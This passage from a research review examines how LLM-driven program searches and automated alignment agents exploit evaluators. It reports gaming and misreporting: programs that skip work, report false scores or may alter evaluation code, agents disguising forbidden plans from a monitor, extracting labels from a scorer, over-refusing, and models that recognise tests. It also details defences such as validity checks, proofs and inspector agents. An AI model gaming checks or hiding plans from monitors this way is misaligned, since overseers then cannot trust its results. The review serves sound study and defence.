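The September study did not remove the transaction exploits, so its results show how unchecked exploits affect scores. Oved and colleagues found programs that scheduled a single transaction per workload in two of AdaEvolve's forty runs. AdaEvolve's expected best score rose from 4,766 with one run to 21,277 with forty. EvoX's rose only from 4,255 to 4,386, and its best programs all placed every transaction.

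Even AdaEvolve's average for a single run is much higher because of the exploits. If both exploiting runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged roughly 3,900. That would put AdaEvolve last of the three methods on this task, although it ranks first in the September table. Averaging over many runs therefore doesn't prevent exploits from distorting the results when an exploit scores several times as high as a legitimate program.

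Running more searches makes exploits easier to find, provided someone reads the winning program. Oved and colleagues point out that one to three runs would rarely have exposed the missing check, while forty runs tested both the evaluator and the search methods.

### Faulty evaluators or exploitative models?

These cases could result from gaps in evaluators that any sufficiently long search would find, or from a tendency of language models toward shortcuts. Earlier work on evolutionary search helps to separate the two explanations because it changed programs at random, without a language model.

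*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), a collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and many colleagues, contains close parallels to several of the recent exploits:

- A search for repairs to a faulty sorting program checked only that the output was in order. The winner returned an empty list, which is never out of order.
- A search for software to brake landing aircraft produced programs that applied an enormous force. The number was too large for the computer to store and registered as zero, which earned a perfect score.
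- In another search, a program deleted the files that held the correct answers. The evaluator then gave perfect scores to that program and to its rivals.

Random variation and selection by score were enough to produce all three. An exploit is therefore weak evidence about the model that wrote it, even when the program has tampered with the measurement. Some of the recent cases also look like ordinary slips. Removing a short slice from a line of code, for example, is the kind of change random mutation makes.

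The transaction figures fit this explanation too. The three affected runs came from 120 runs of 200 candidates, so if the exploit arose once in each, it appeared about once in every 8,000 candidates. The best of the 8,000 independent samples for this task scored about a fifth as high as AdaEvolve's best program, so apparently none of them contained the full exploit. If independent sampling also produced it at a rate of one in 8,000, there would be a 37% chance of finding none in 8,000 samples. These figures are therefore not evidence that the loop made the model more likely to invent the exploit, though the loop clearly copied it once it existed.

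Collections of anecdotes can't show how common exploits are, because their editors choose the surprising cases and no one records how many searches went normally. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the sequel to the 2020 collection, has the same limitation. It contains 26 accounts of work by more than 100 researchers across machine learning, and many of the accounts come from reinforcement learning. The sequel does strengthen the case that very different kinds of optimisation produce exploits.

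Dharna and colleagues also argue that large general-purpose models can make existing failures worse. In program search, one likely reason is that a language model can make several related changes in one edit. The program that removed the GPU memory limit also had to catch the resulting error, and neither change would have achieved anything alone. Random mutation would rarely make both at once. Models trained on programmers' work routinely write code that catches errors, so a model could produce this exploit without aiming to evade the limit.

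Researchers can test whether some models are more prone to exploits by changing the model and keeping the evaluator the same. Oved and colleagues did this on three tasks with gemini-2.5-flash. All 118 of its best transaction schedules were complete, compared with 117 of 120 for gpt-5-mini. This is weak evidence of a difference, because if three exploits fell at random among all 238 runs, all three would be gpt-5-mini's about one time in eight. Gemini-2.5-flash did produce exploits on Cloudcast, where three of its winners had false prices.

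Poudel and colleagues expect stronger reasoning models to respect boundaries that the software doesn't enforce. That is plausible, but their long run used a Qwen model with its reasoning switched off, and they didn't compare it with a stronger model. It is also unclear whether the model had clear instructions to leave the code alone. The researchers say that OpenEvolve's default prompt never mentioned the markers, but the prompt they describe includes an instruction to edit the marked region, and a comment in the starting program explained the markers' purpose. If the model ignored clear instructions, we could learn more about it from this case than from a missing slice alone.

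Current evidence that exploits arise from gaps in evaluators is much stronger than evidence that they depend on the choice of model. The same model and search methods produced exploits in 22 of 120 runs on PRISM and in none of 240 on the two tasks whose evaluators check the answer. The choice of model may affect how soon a search finds a gap and how complicated the exploits can be. Measuring that would take many more runs, using random mutation and several language models on the same flawed evaluator.

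## Checks that protect the evaluator

Most known exploits used a gap that someone could have closed beforehand. Researchers have tried defences ranging from a line of code that counts circles to a machine-checked proof. But they have rarely run the same search with and without a defence, so most evidence about what works comes from single cases.

### Rejecting invalid results

The most direct defence is to check each candidate's output and refuse to score it if it breaks the task's rules. Beck and colleagues added such checks after programs exploited their evaluator for the sets problem. The revised evaluator accepts only distinct, non-negative whole numbers that include 0, and rejects numbers large enough to overflow the computer's arithmetic. It then calculates the score itself and rejects any program that reported a different one.

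Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide to writing evaluators for AlphaEvolve, favours low scores over rejection. It divides tests into three tiers: whether a program is safe and permitted to run, whether its results are correct, and how well it performs. A program that fails the first tier should get a score such as −10,000, which makes AlphaEvolve ignore it. In the second tier, the guide recommends partial credit, so a program that passes four of five tests should score 0.8 to show that it is nearly right. Even a hard limit should become a penalty based on how close the result is to being valid. The guide also suggests a −10,000 penalty for exploits in this tier, but doesn't explain how to tell an exploit from a legitimate attempt that nearly succeeds.

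Cheng and colleagues also prefer penalizing a broken program to scoring it zero, because it may contain useful code. In one of their searches, a program hit a 600-second time limit. A repaired version ran in 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run.

Partial credit is risky when a program can make up for the penalty elsewhere, as on PRISM, where programs that served 2% of requests lost less than a point for it. An evaluator could avoid this by scoring every incomplete solution below every complete one. In transaction scheduling, an incomplete schedule could score the fraction of transactions it contains minus 1, while complete schedules keep their usual positive scores. A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions would then score −0.99, and one with 299 about −0.003. The more complete of the two would still rank higher, but neither could outrank a complete schedule. This arrangement is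 an inference from the two pieces of advice, and no study has tested it.

### Separate code and exact arithmetic

Some exploits, such as the false prices on Cloudcast, work again when the winning program is rerun under the same evaluator. A second check therefore needs its own code and its own copy of the task data.

Beck and colleagues ran their circle-packing check on two records that other groups had posted online, and both records failed. After the team shrank the circles slightly to make the packings valid, one score fell below the best earlier published result. The other still beat the team's own record, but only by about three times the smallest difference that standard floating-point numbers can represent at that size.

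Their record beat the previous published one by less than eight billionths, so the tolerance for rounding error matters. The usual version of their check accepts overlaps of up to a ten-billionth. A valid packing would still pass if all 26 radii were enlarged by half that amount, which would add 1.3 billionths to its score. They set the tolerance to zero for the record, but warn that validity can still depend on the order in which the computer does the arithmetic.

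Exact arithmetic removes this uncertainty. Decimal coordinates and radii can be written exactly as fractions, and squaring both sides of the no-overlap rule leaves only additions and multiplications, so a program that works with exact fractions can check all 325 pairs of circles without rounding. This takes almost no time for 26 circles, though exact arithmetic can become slow in long calculations.

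An evaluator's tolerance can also be too loose to verify a small improvement. On Erdős' minimum-overlap problem, the evaluator accepts a reported bound if it is within about 0.0001 of the value the evaluator calculates. The best bound that Beck and colleagues found beat AlphaEvolve's by only about 0.00004. If the search ranks programs by the reported bound, a slightly misreported bound could look like a record of that size. Nothing suggests that this happened in their case, and scoring programs by the recalculated bound would prevent it.

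### Formal proof

Some outputs are too large to test by running them. Google DeepMind faced this problem when searching for quantum circuits, the sequences of operations that a quantum computer performs, that use fewer resources. Neither ordinary computers nor today's quantum machines can run these circuits, so Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, replaced tests with proofs in Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

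For each problem, the researchers write a specification, a Lean file that states what the circuit must do and how to count the resources it uses, usually as the number of qubits (units of quantum memory) multiplied by the number of T gates (a particularly resource-intensive operation). They leave blanks for the circuit, its claimed resource count and the proofs of both. Teams of Gemini 4 agents then fill in the blanks.

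The agents can edit files in their workspace, so one could weaken the statement it has to prove or add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. A separate program therefore compares each submission with a frozen copy of the specification. It checks that the statements and definitions are unchanged and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.

The search reduced the computing resources needed for a fusion simulation by a factor of 11.8, and for two chemical simulations by factors of 8.2 and 2.5. These are DeepMind's own figures, and Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) points out that the company's announcement mentions no independent evaluation. But DeepMind has published the specifications and solutions, so outsiders can rerun the proofs.

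A proof covers every input in the specification, while tests cover only the inputs someone tries. An October 2026 search by Anthropic, Harvard and QuEra Computing used Claude Mythos 5 to design quantum circuits and scored them with an ordinary evaluator. The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study* repeats the caution that sampled tests are evidence of correctness but can't show that a circuit works on every input. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* reports that one of the designs deliberately permits rare failures, about one in ten thousand for the inputs studied. A circuit with that failure rate has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests, so an accidental fault of the same size would be easy to miss.

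Proofs are slower than tests, and sometimes tests are enough to achieve most of the improvement. For a routine that computes the arcsine function, Shirobokov and colleagues first allowed only circuits that an ordinary computer can simulate, so testing took seconds. The score, where lower is better, fell from over 108 million to 415,000. They then used proofs, which allowed a wider choice of operations and lowered the score by another 11%.

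The main weakness of formal proof is that it shows a result meets the specification, which may not fully capture the goal. Some agents exploited the way a specification counted Toffoli gates, another resource-intensive operation, and improved their official scores without improving the circuit. The researchers and agent teams closed these loopholes by revising the specification. A strict specification can also exclude good answers. In the simulation of a light-sensitive molecule, circuits have to be correct even for physically impossible starting states, because the published baseline was.

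### Fixing parameters at run time

Another defence lets candidates edit anything, then overwrites the important settings just before each candidate runs. *Progress over Points* does this for the NanoGPT speedrun, a community contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Contestants had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under three.

A program could cheat in this contest by testing itself on easier text or by redefining the loss, the measure of prediction error that has to fall to 3.28. The evaluator therefore inserts its own training data, validation data, validation sequence length and loss function into every program. It also fixes the masks that control which words the model can use for each prediction.

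With this method, a forbidden edit can stay in the file but has no effect on the measurement, so the method doesn't depend on noticing the edit, as the locked region in the CacheCraft search does. However, the search can no longer discover a better loss function for training, which the paper presents as a necessary trade-off. A search of about 900 programs still reduced the time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds. The paper doesn't compare this with a search without the protections, so we can't tell how many exploits they prevented.

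Overwriting settings also doesn't stop a program from exploiting the formula that combines the measurements. The search multiplies the average time per training step by the final loss and ranks programs with lower products higher. A program that halved the time per step but let the loss rise from 3.28 to 5 would reduce the product by almost a quarter, even though it would fail the contest. Unless the database separately enforces the 3.28 limit, the search could favour such a program as a parent.

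### Small edits and whole-file rewrites

Cheng and colleagues report that whole-file rewrites lead to more frequent and subtler exploits than small edits do. They give two examples, the deleted GPU memory limit and the uncopied data, but no counts. The examples show that rewrites can cause exploits, but not how much more often they do so than small edits.

Rewrites give the model access to code outside the marked region, and they also let it change more at once than small edits do. The comparison doesn't separate these two differences. An experiment could separate them by allowing complete rewrites inside the marked region while the software blocks any change outside it. If exploits then became rare, access would be the main problem, and searches could keep the variety that rewrites bring. The memory-limit case suggests that access matters a good deal, since the deleted variable could have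 been outside the editable region.

Cheng and colleagues compare a limit on changed lines to the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, which keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself. The comparison holds for a single edit, but a hundred small edits can take a program far from where it started. A single small edit can also be an exploit, as when one removed a short slice from a CacheCraft program.

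One recommendation is to start with small edits. If the search needs more structural variety, people should remove any code it doesn't need to change and then move to rewrites.

### Hidden test data

Test cases that the search never sees can reveal programs that have memorised the visible ones. Cheng and colleagues recommend a separate validation set, a wide range of test cases and a penalty for long programs, which are more likely to contain answers for particular cases. When they tested a cloud-scheduling search on only one pattern of machine availability, its programs did worse on new workloads. Testing on varied patterns reduced the problem.

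They also varied how much they told the model about its results on this task. Showing it only the total cost led to a 7.7% saving, and adding details of the five worst cases raised this to 13.0%. A breakdown of every case gave 10.2%, and they attribute the drop to overfitting. Showing less of the test data may therefore help even without a hidden set, although a difference of this size on one task could be partly due to chance.

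Testing on hidden data doesn't catch programs that break a rule the evaluator fails to enforce. A scheduler that skips 99 of 100 transactions will skip them in a hidden workload too and score just as well there. Hidden data also becomes less useful each time its scores influence the search, because the scores leak information about the data. The Ladder limits this leak.

### A second agent that inspects candidates

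*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a search system from NEC that uses a language model to look for exploits that no rule covers. After a coding agent writes a candidate and the evaluator scores it, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper excludes any candidate flagged as an exploit from the pool of possible parents.

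The researchers tested Vesper on packing 26 circles, running each set-up twice with 40 million tokens per run. The inspector was always gpt-5.1-codex-mini. Some set-ups also let the coding agents look up earlier attempts in the database.

| Model writing the candidates | Looks up earlier attempts | Candidates per run, without and with inspector | Flagged | Best valid score without inspector | Best valid score with inspector |
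|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 742, 568 | 16.6% | 2.63599 | 2.63110 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 452, 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 90, 87 | 0% | 2.63598 | 2.61232 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 110, 101 | 0% | 2.63586 | 2.62721 |

Without the inspector, the larger model's programs reached scores above ten billion. These scores were false, because the circles' total area can't exceed the square's, which caps the sum of their radii at about 2.88. No such scores remained when the inspector was used.

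The inspector did not lead to better packings, however. Ishibashi and colleagues write that the larger model did better with it, but their table shows that with the inspector this model tied in one set-up and scored lower in the other. The "without" column excludes false scores, those above 3, which the researchers removed after the search had finished. These scores could therefore influence the choice of parents during the search, yet it still found packings as good as any in the table. With only two runs per set-up, a good packing might have appeared before the exploit did, or on an island the exploit had not reached.

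The inspector also had a drawback, in that it reduced the number of candidates by about a quarter for the larger model and by 3% to 8% for the smaller one. The smaller model's reduction seems too small to explain its lower scores, which are more likely due to chance.

Ishibashi and colleagues report how often the inspector flagged candidates, but not how often it was wrong. Nobody independently labelled the candidates, so some of the flagged 7.8% and 16.6% may have been legitimate, and the inspector may have missed some exploits. The smaller model's 0% flag rate is more credible, because none of its scores were impossible even without the inspector. The researchers conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, but they base this on two models and one task.

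On this task, rejecting any score above 2.88 would have stopped the most extreme exploits, with no need for an inspector. An inspector is probably more useful when no such limit exists or when the false gain is small, but Vesper's experiment didn't test either case.

### When the check runs

Checking each candidate before it can become a parent stops an exploit from being inherited. A check at the end of a run can only discard the winner. By then, programs that use the exploit may have been most of the parents for hundreds of candidates, and the best program without it may date from before it appeared.

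An early check can stop an exploit from spreading even if it misses some copies. In the previous section's population example, each copy of a rare exploit has four exploiting children on average. If an inspector catches a fraction c of them, the average falls to 4 × (1 − c), so the exploit tends to die out if c is above 75%. This assumes that the inspector judges each copy independently. An inspector that misunderstands an exploit will probably pass nearly every copy of it, and no study has measured which case is closer to how inspectors behave.

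Early checks cost more because they run more often, but a search can save money by checking only candidates that are about to influence it. Hill Sampling, for example, has at most one new parent per round. It could check the highest-scoring edit before accepting it and move on to the next one if that edit fails. Its record run of 7,168 edits might then have needed only a few dozen checks. Systems where any stored program can become a parent would need to check more candidates.

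DeepMind's quantum search checks proofs before teams share solutions. A shared wiki stores the best verified circuit for each problem, and new teams can start from it without reviewing the code. Across the three scientific simulations, 15% of the cost reduction on average came from ideas that teams took from one another's wiki entries or Lean files. Another 24% came from scheduled conferences, where agents also exchange unproved ideas. An unproved idea can mislead another team for a while, but it doesn't count as a result until someone proves it.

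### Does patching leave the exploits nobody notices?

People often add a check after finding an exploit. Cheng and colleagues did this for missing experts, Beck and colleagues for the sets problem, and DeepMind's researchers for gate counts.

One objection to this approach is that patching is itself a selection loop. The search produces exploits, people remove the ones they notice, and the rest survive. After several rounds, the remaining exploits are likely to be the ones that look most like honest progress, and if people stop finding exploits, it may be only because they no longer recognise them. No study has tracked an evaluator through successive patches to test this, but the objection depends only on some exploits being harder to notice than others.

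Two independent reviews could give a rough estimate of how many exploits remain undiscovered. Suppose one reviewer finds six exploits, another finds five, and three are on both lists. The method biologists use to estimate animal populations gives a total of 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. The reviewers found eight between them, which leaves about two. The real number is probably higher, because the method assumes all exploits are equally easy to find. This use of the method is a suggestion, not an established practice.

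The objection is strongest against patches that block one particular trick, and much weaker when the evaluator checks everything that makes an answer valid. For circle packing, the evaluator must check that there are 26 circles, that each lies inside the square, that no two overlap, and that the score is the sum of their radii. These checks block every exploit that depends on an invalid answer, apart from what the rounding tolerance lets through. The evaluator doesn't need to anticipate tricks, because a program that produces a valid packing has done the task, however strange the program is. This is consistent with the October audit by Oved and colleagues, which found no invalid winners in 120 circle-packing runs.

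Vesper's false scores came from the same task, so a complete list of rules is not enough. Ishibashi and colleagues don't explain how the programs reached ten billion, but their agents had unrestricted access to the files in their working folder, including the evaluation code, so they may have been able to change the check itself. The check has to run where candidates can't alter it and calculate the score from the output instead of accepting a reported number.

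Many tasks have no complete list of this kind. A scheduling program has to work on workloads that nobody has seen yet, and rules about its output on three test workloads can't guarantee that it will. A formal proof can cover every input, but someone still has to write the specification, and the Toffoli loophole shows that experts can leave a gap in one. A specification is at least shorter than the thousands of programs a search produces, and people can read all of it before the search begins.

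## Search guided by safety metrics and model judges

Researchers use a reward model, a language model acting as a judge, or a benchmark of test situations to score a model's answers for deception or dangerous help. No list of rules can establish whether an answer has either problem, whereas an evaluator for circle packing can check every rule that makes a packing valid. All three scoring methods make mistakes, so a search for higher scores can find programs that exploit those mistakes as well as programs that are real improvements.

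A judge that is accurate on most text can still mislead a search, because the successes a search looks for are rare. Suppose a search tries 100,000 prompts to find some that make a model respond unsafely, and 100 of them do. A judge that recognises all 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the safe responses will flag another 999. About 91% of the apparent successes are then false, even before the search starts to select for the judge's mistakes. The problem gets worse as the model under test gets safer, because real successes become rarer while the judge still makes as many mistakes.

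### A search that fooled its own evaluator

Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 project, ran into this problem when automating red teaming, the practice of probing a model for ways to make it behave unsafely. It searched over prompts instead of programs, but used a similar loop, with a MAP-Elites archive that kept the best prompt of each kind. A reward model scored each prompt by estimating the probability that the target model's response was unsafe.

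Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, reports in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that the search produced prompts so unlike ordinary text that the reward model also failed on them. It began to classify safe responses as unsafe, and ineffective prompts filled the archive. The team then switched to a judge that compares candidates instead of scoring them one at a time, which Samvelyan says was more resilient.

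One plausible reason is that a prompt with a stored score of 0.99 stays in the archive until another prompt scores higher, whereas a comparison-based judge can examine it again whenever a rival appears. If an ineffective prompt has an independent 70% chance of winning each comparison with a real attack, it has less than a 3% chance of surviving ten of them. But if the judge makes the same mistake every time, the prompt survives them all. Samvelyan's account includes no figures, and the team may have changed the judging model at the same time, so the account is weak evidence that comparisons are better in general.

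Another defence is to limit what the judge reads. In ACES, a project from the same collection, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that listed skills the puzzles did not need, and the second model included those skills in its labels. The researchers solved this by showing the second model only the code. That would not work for a judge of honesty, which has to read the text that might mislead it.

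### Agents that look for safety training methods

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applies this kind of search to ten faults in language models. These include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output). Each candidate is a program that trains a small open model to behave better.

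For each fault, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. Read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier methods, whose code is also available.
2. Choose a method, which may extend an earlier one, and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to a monitoring model, which rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.
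4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator and share the result with the other agents.

The agents read the scores and decide what to build on, instead of having a sampling rule choose the parents. When the researchers stopped agents from seeing one another's results on sycophancy, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, but each version was run only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

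The score combines three to five benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculates what share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method closes. For example, a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 closes 60% of the gap. The evaluator then takes the geometric mean of these shares, which favours methods that improve results on every benchmark. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps gives a score of 43%, whereas the ordinary average would be 63%. If a method fails to improve the result on even one benchmark, it scores zero. The evaluator rejects any method that causes a statistically clear drop in general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following.

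The agents know which benchmarks count towards the score, but they never see the test examples. The researchers also held back three further tests:

- another benchmark for each fault, which measures the same behaviour in a different setting
- Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents new conversations to provoke the fault, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower ratings being safer
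- models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones used in the search.

### What the held-out tests showed

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The researchers used held-out scores to choose among the leading methods for the audits and the larger models. The chosen methods improved nearly every audit result and kept their advantage on larger models.

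The improvement depended heavily on the test. On deception, the best method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, but the chosen method lowered the audit rating only from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way to a perfect 1. On prompt injection, the audit rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to 1.

Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard for these two faults. The search never used the audit ratings, so they are a rare check on whether methods with higher scores still behaved better.

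| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception, audit rating | Prompt injection, audit rating |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the benefit came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. Above that, higher scores did not measurably improve results on deception and improved them only slightly on prompt injection. The search may have already gained all it could from the benchmarks, or such small models may have been close to their limit. With only four methods per fault, it is also possible that higher scores continued to help, but by less.

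The number of benchmarks in the score seems to matter a lot. When agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 71% of its gap. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2% and −12%, the latter being worse than no training. Three other teams each optimised one jailbreak benchmark, which tests whether a model complies with harmful requests worded to get around its safety training. Each team raised its score on the benchmark it optimised, but the average change on other benchmarks was close to zero.

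### How the search used up the permitted losses

A model can look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. The researchers expected this in a larger experiment, in which twelve agents spent a week reducing ten faults at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. This time the score came from the Petri ratings. The evaluator rejected any candidate that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the untrained model. It also rejected candidates that produced gibberish, which a judge rates as safe because it contains nothing harmful.

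The highest-scoring candidate reached 48.0 but refused too much to be accepted. The best accepted candidate scored 21.6 and only just passed the refusal check, since its refusal rating exceeded the untrained model's by as much as the margin of error allowed.

Something similar happened to instruction-following in the main experiment, where the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following fell in all ten chosen models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and all ten passed. Chance alone could explain any one of these drops, but it is unlikely to explain all ten. A search will tend to find results that lose as much as a check permits, so the check needs enough test examples to detect the smallest loss that matters.

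In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This comparison somewhat favours the search, because the researchers used the same audit to pick the best result and to measure it.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

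The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

However, the people couldn't test or revise their ideas, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150. Even if people and agents had equally good ideas, the best of 150 agent methods would usually beat the best of about four human ideas. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability checks and improved the score, but an agent whose method failed a check could try another.

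The size of the agents' lead on deception depends on which methods are compared. Anthropic's chart compares the agents' average of 85% over several runs with an average of 20% for the human proposals. Anthropic also writes that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one. Both of those methods trained the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of testing many variations than for the agents' research judgement. Chen and colleagues also don't treat it as a direct comparison, and they suggest that people could refine the methods that agents find.

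### Cheating and other ways to raise the score

After the runs, Claude models read the agents' records, including their reasoning, and identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. None became a reported result.

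The true number may be higher than 2.4%, because the monitors could miss cheating that an agent's reasoning doesn't mention. The 2.4% also covers only rule-breaking. In the week-long search on the 32-billion-parameter model, the evaluator rejected 20% of candidates for refusing too much, although training a model to refuse more breaks no rule and requires no intent to cheat.

### Other searches on alignment metrics

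An earlier 2026 project shows that a held-out test can fail too. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak one, and a score of 1 means it did as well as it would if trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

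The agents also found exploits that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On coding problems, they grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often right. They extracted correct labels from the evaluator by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

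Wen and colleagues had set aside test data from a different distribution, such as harder coding problems. Methods that relied on these patterns still did well on it, presumably because the harder problems had the same patterns. They therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets. The method that did best on the main task, which was predicting which chat responses people prefer, also carried over to mathematics and coding. But one of the leading methods gained only half a point when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and that gain could be noise.

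Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe an agent that adjusts a model's training data and settings to fix a specific fault, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The agent tries to reduce unsafe answers without making the model overcautious on harmless questions. On sycophancy, the model's failure rate was 5.3% on held-out question types that the agent had generated, while its sycophancy rate on an outside benchmark fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests measure different things, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the agent's held-out set alone would have led readers to expect a better result on the outside benchmark.

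### A method chosen after 200 rounds

Suppose a search runs for 200 rounds to find a method that makes a small model more honest. The benchmark contains 200 situations in which a user pressures the model to say something false, and a judge marks each answer as honest or not. The untrained model scores 50%, and the winning method scores 84%.

Luck can explain only part of the gain. If all 200 methods had a true score of 76%, the luckiest would typically score about 84%. The real figure for luck is probably smaller, because every method faces the same 200 situations. Several other explanations remain:

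- The model has become more honest.
- It has learned to resist the benchmark's particular wording.
- It no longer commits to any answer, so the judge finds nothing false. One of the human proposals in the study by Chen and colleagues includes a check for this.
- It contradicts users whether they are right or wrong.
- It writes in a style that the judge mistakes for honesty.
- It recognises tests and behaves differently in ordinary use.

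One test can separate most of these. The model answers new factual questions in a new format, such as an exchange of emails. Each question has a neutral version, a version that presses the model towards a false answer, and a version that applies the same pressure towards the true answer. People, rather than the original judge, check the replies against the known facts.

| Explanation | Neutral question | Pressure towards a false answer | Pressure towards the true answer |
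|---|---|---|---|
| More honest | Right | Right | Right |
| Resists only the benchmark's wording | Right | Wrong | Right |
| No longer commits to an answer | Vague | Vague | Vague |
| Contradicts users | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Misleads the judge through style | Right | Wrong | Right |

Two rows are identical, but people can tell those explanations apart by grading the original benchmark answers again. If the judge was at fault, the 84% will fall. The team can measure luck by retraining the model with a new random seed and testing it on new situations in the old format.

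A model that recognises tests could still pass all of this. In their larger experiments, Chen and colleagues reject candidates that show more signs of recognising a test than the untrained model does, but this catches only recognition visible in the replies. A better test would use conversations that closely resemble ordinary use, though it is hard to be sure that a model can't tell the difference.

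Like any hidden test, this one loses its value once its results steer the search, so the team can use it only once.

### Are safety metrics too easy to game?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could produce convincing results with critical errors that nobody notices, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear measure of success and are hard to supervise. People and agents could miss the same errors and wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

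Chen and colleagues reply that their task avoids much of this danger because benchmarks chosen beforehand decide whether a method works. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that tasks scored by an easily checked number are suitable even for AI systems that people don't trust. People would still choose the metrics, and frmsaul accepts that some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, are hard to turn into a number.

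The held-out results support using this kind of search for faults that several good benchmarks already measure. Tests outside the search exposed methods that worked on only one benchmark, and most of the chosen methods passed audits that were not used to select them. But these tests can't reveal faults they don't measure, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

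Deciding whether a set of benchmarks represents deception well enough also requires the kind of judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues. The blog version of the study by Chen and colleagues is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "Well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better.
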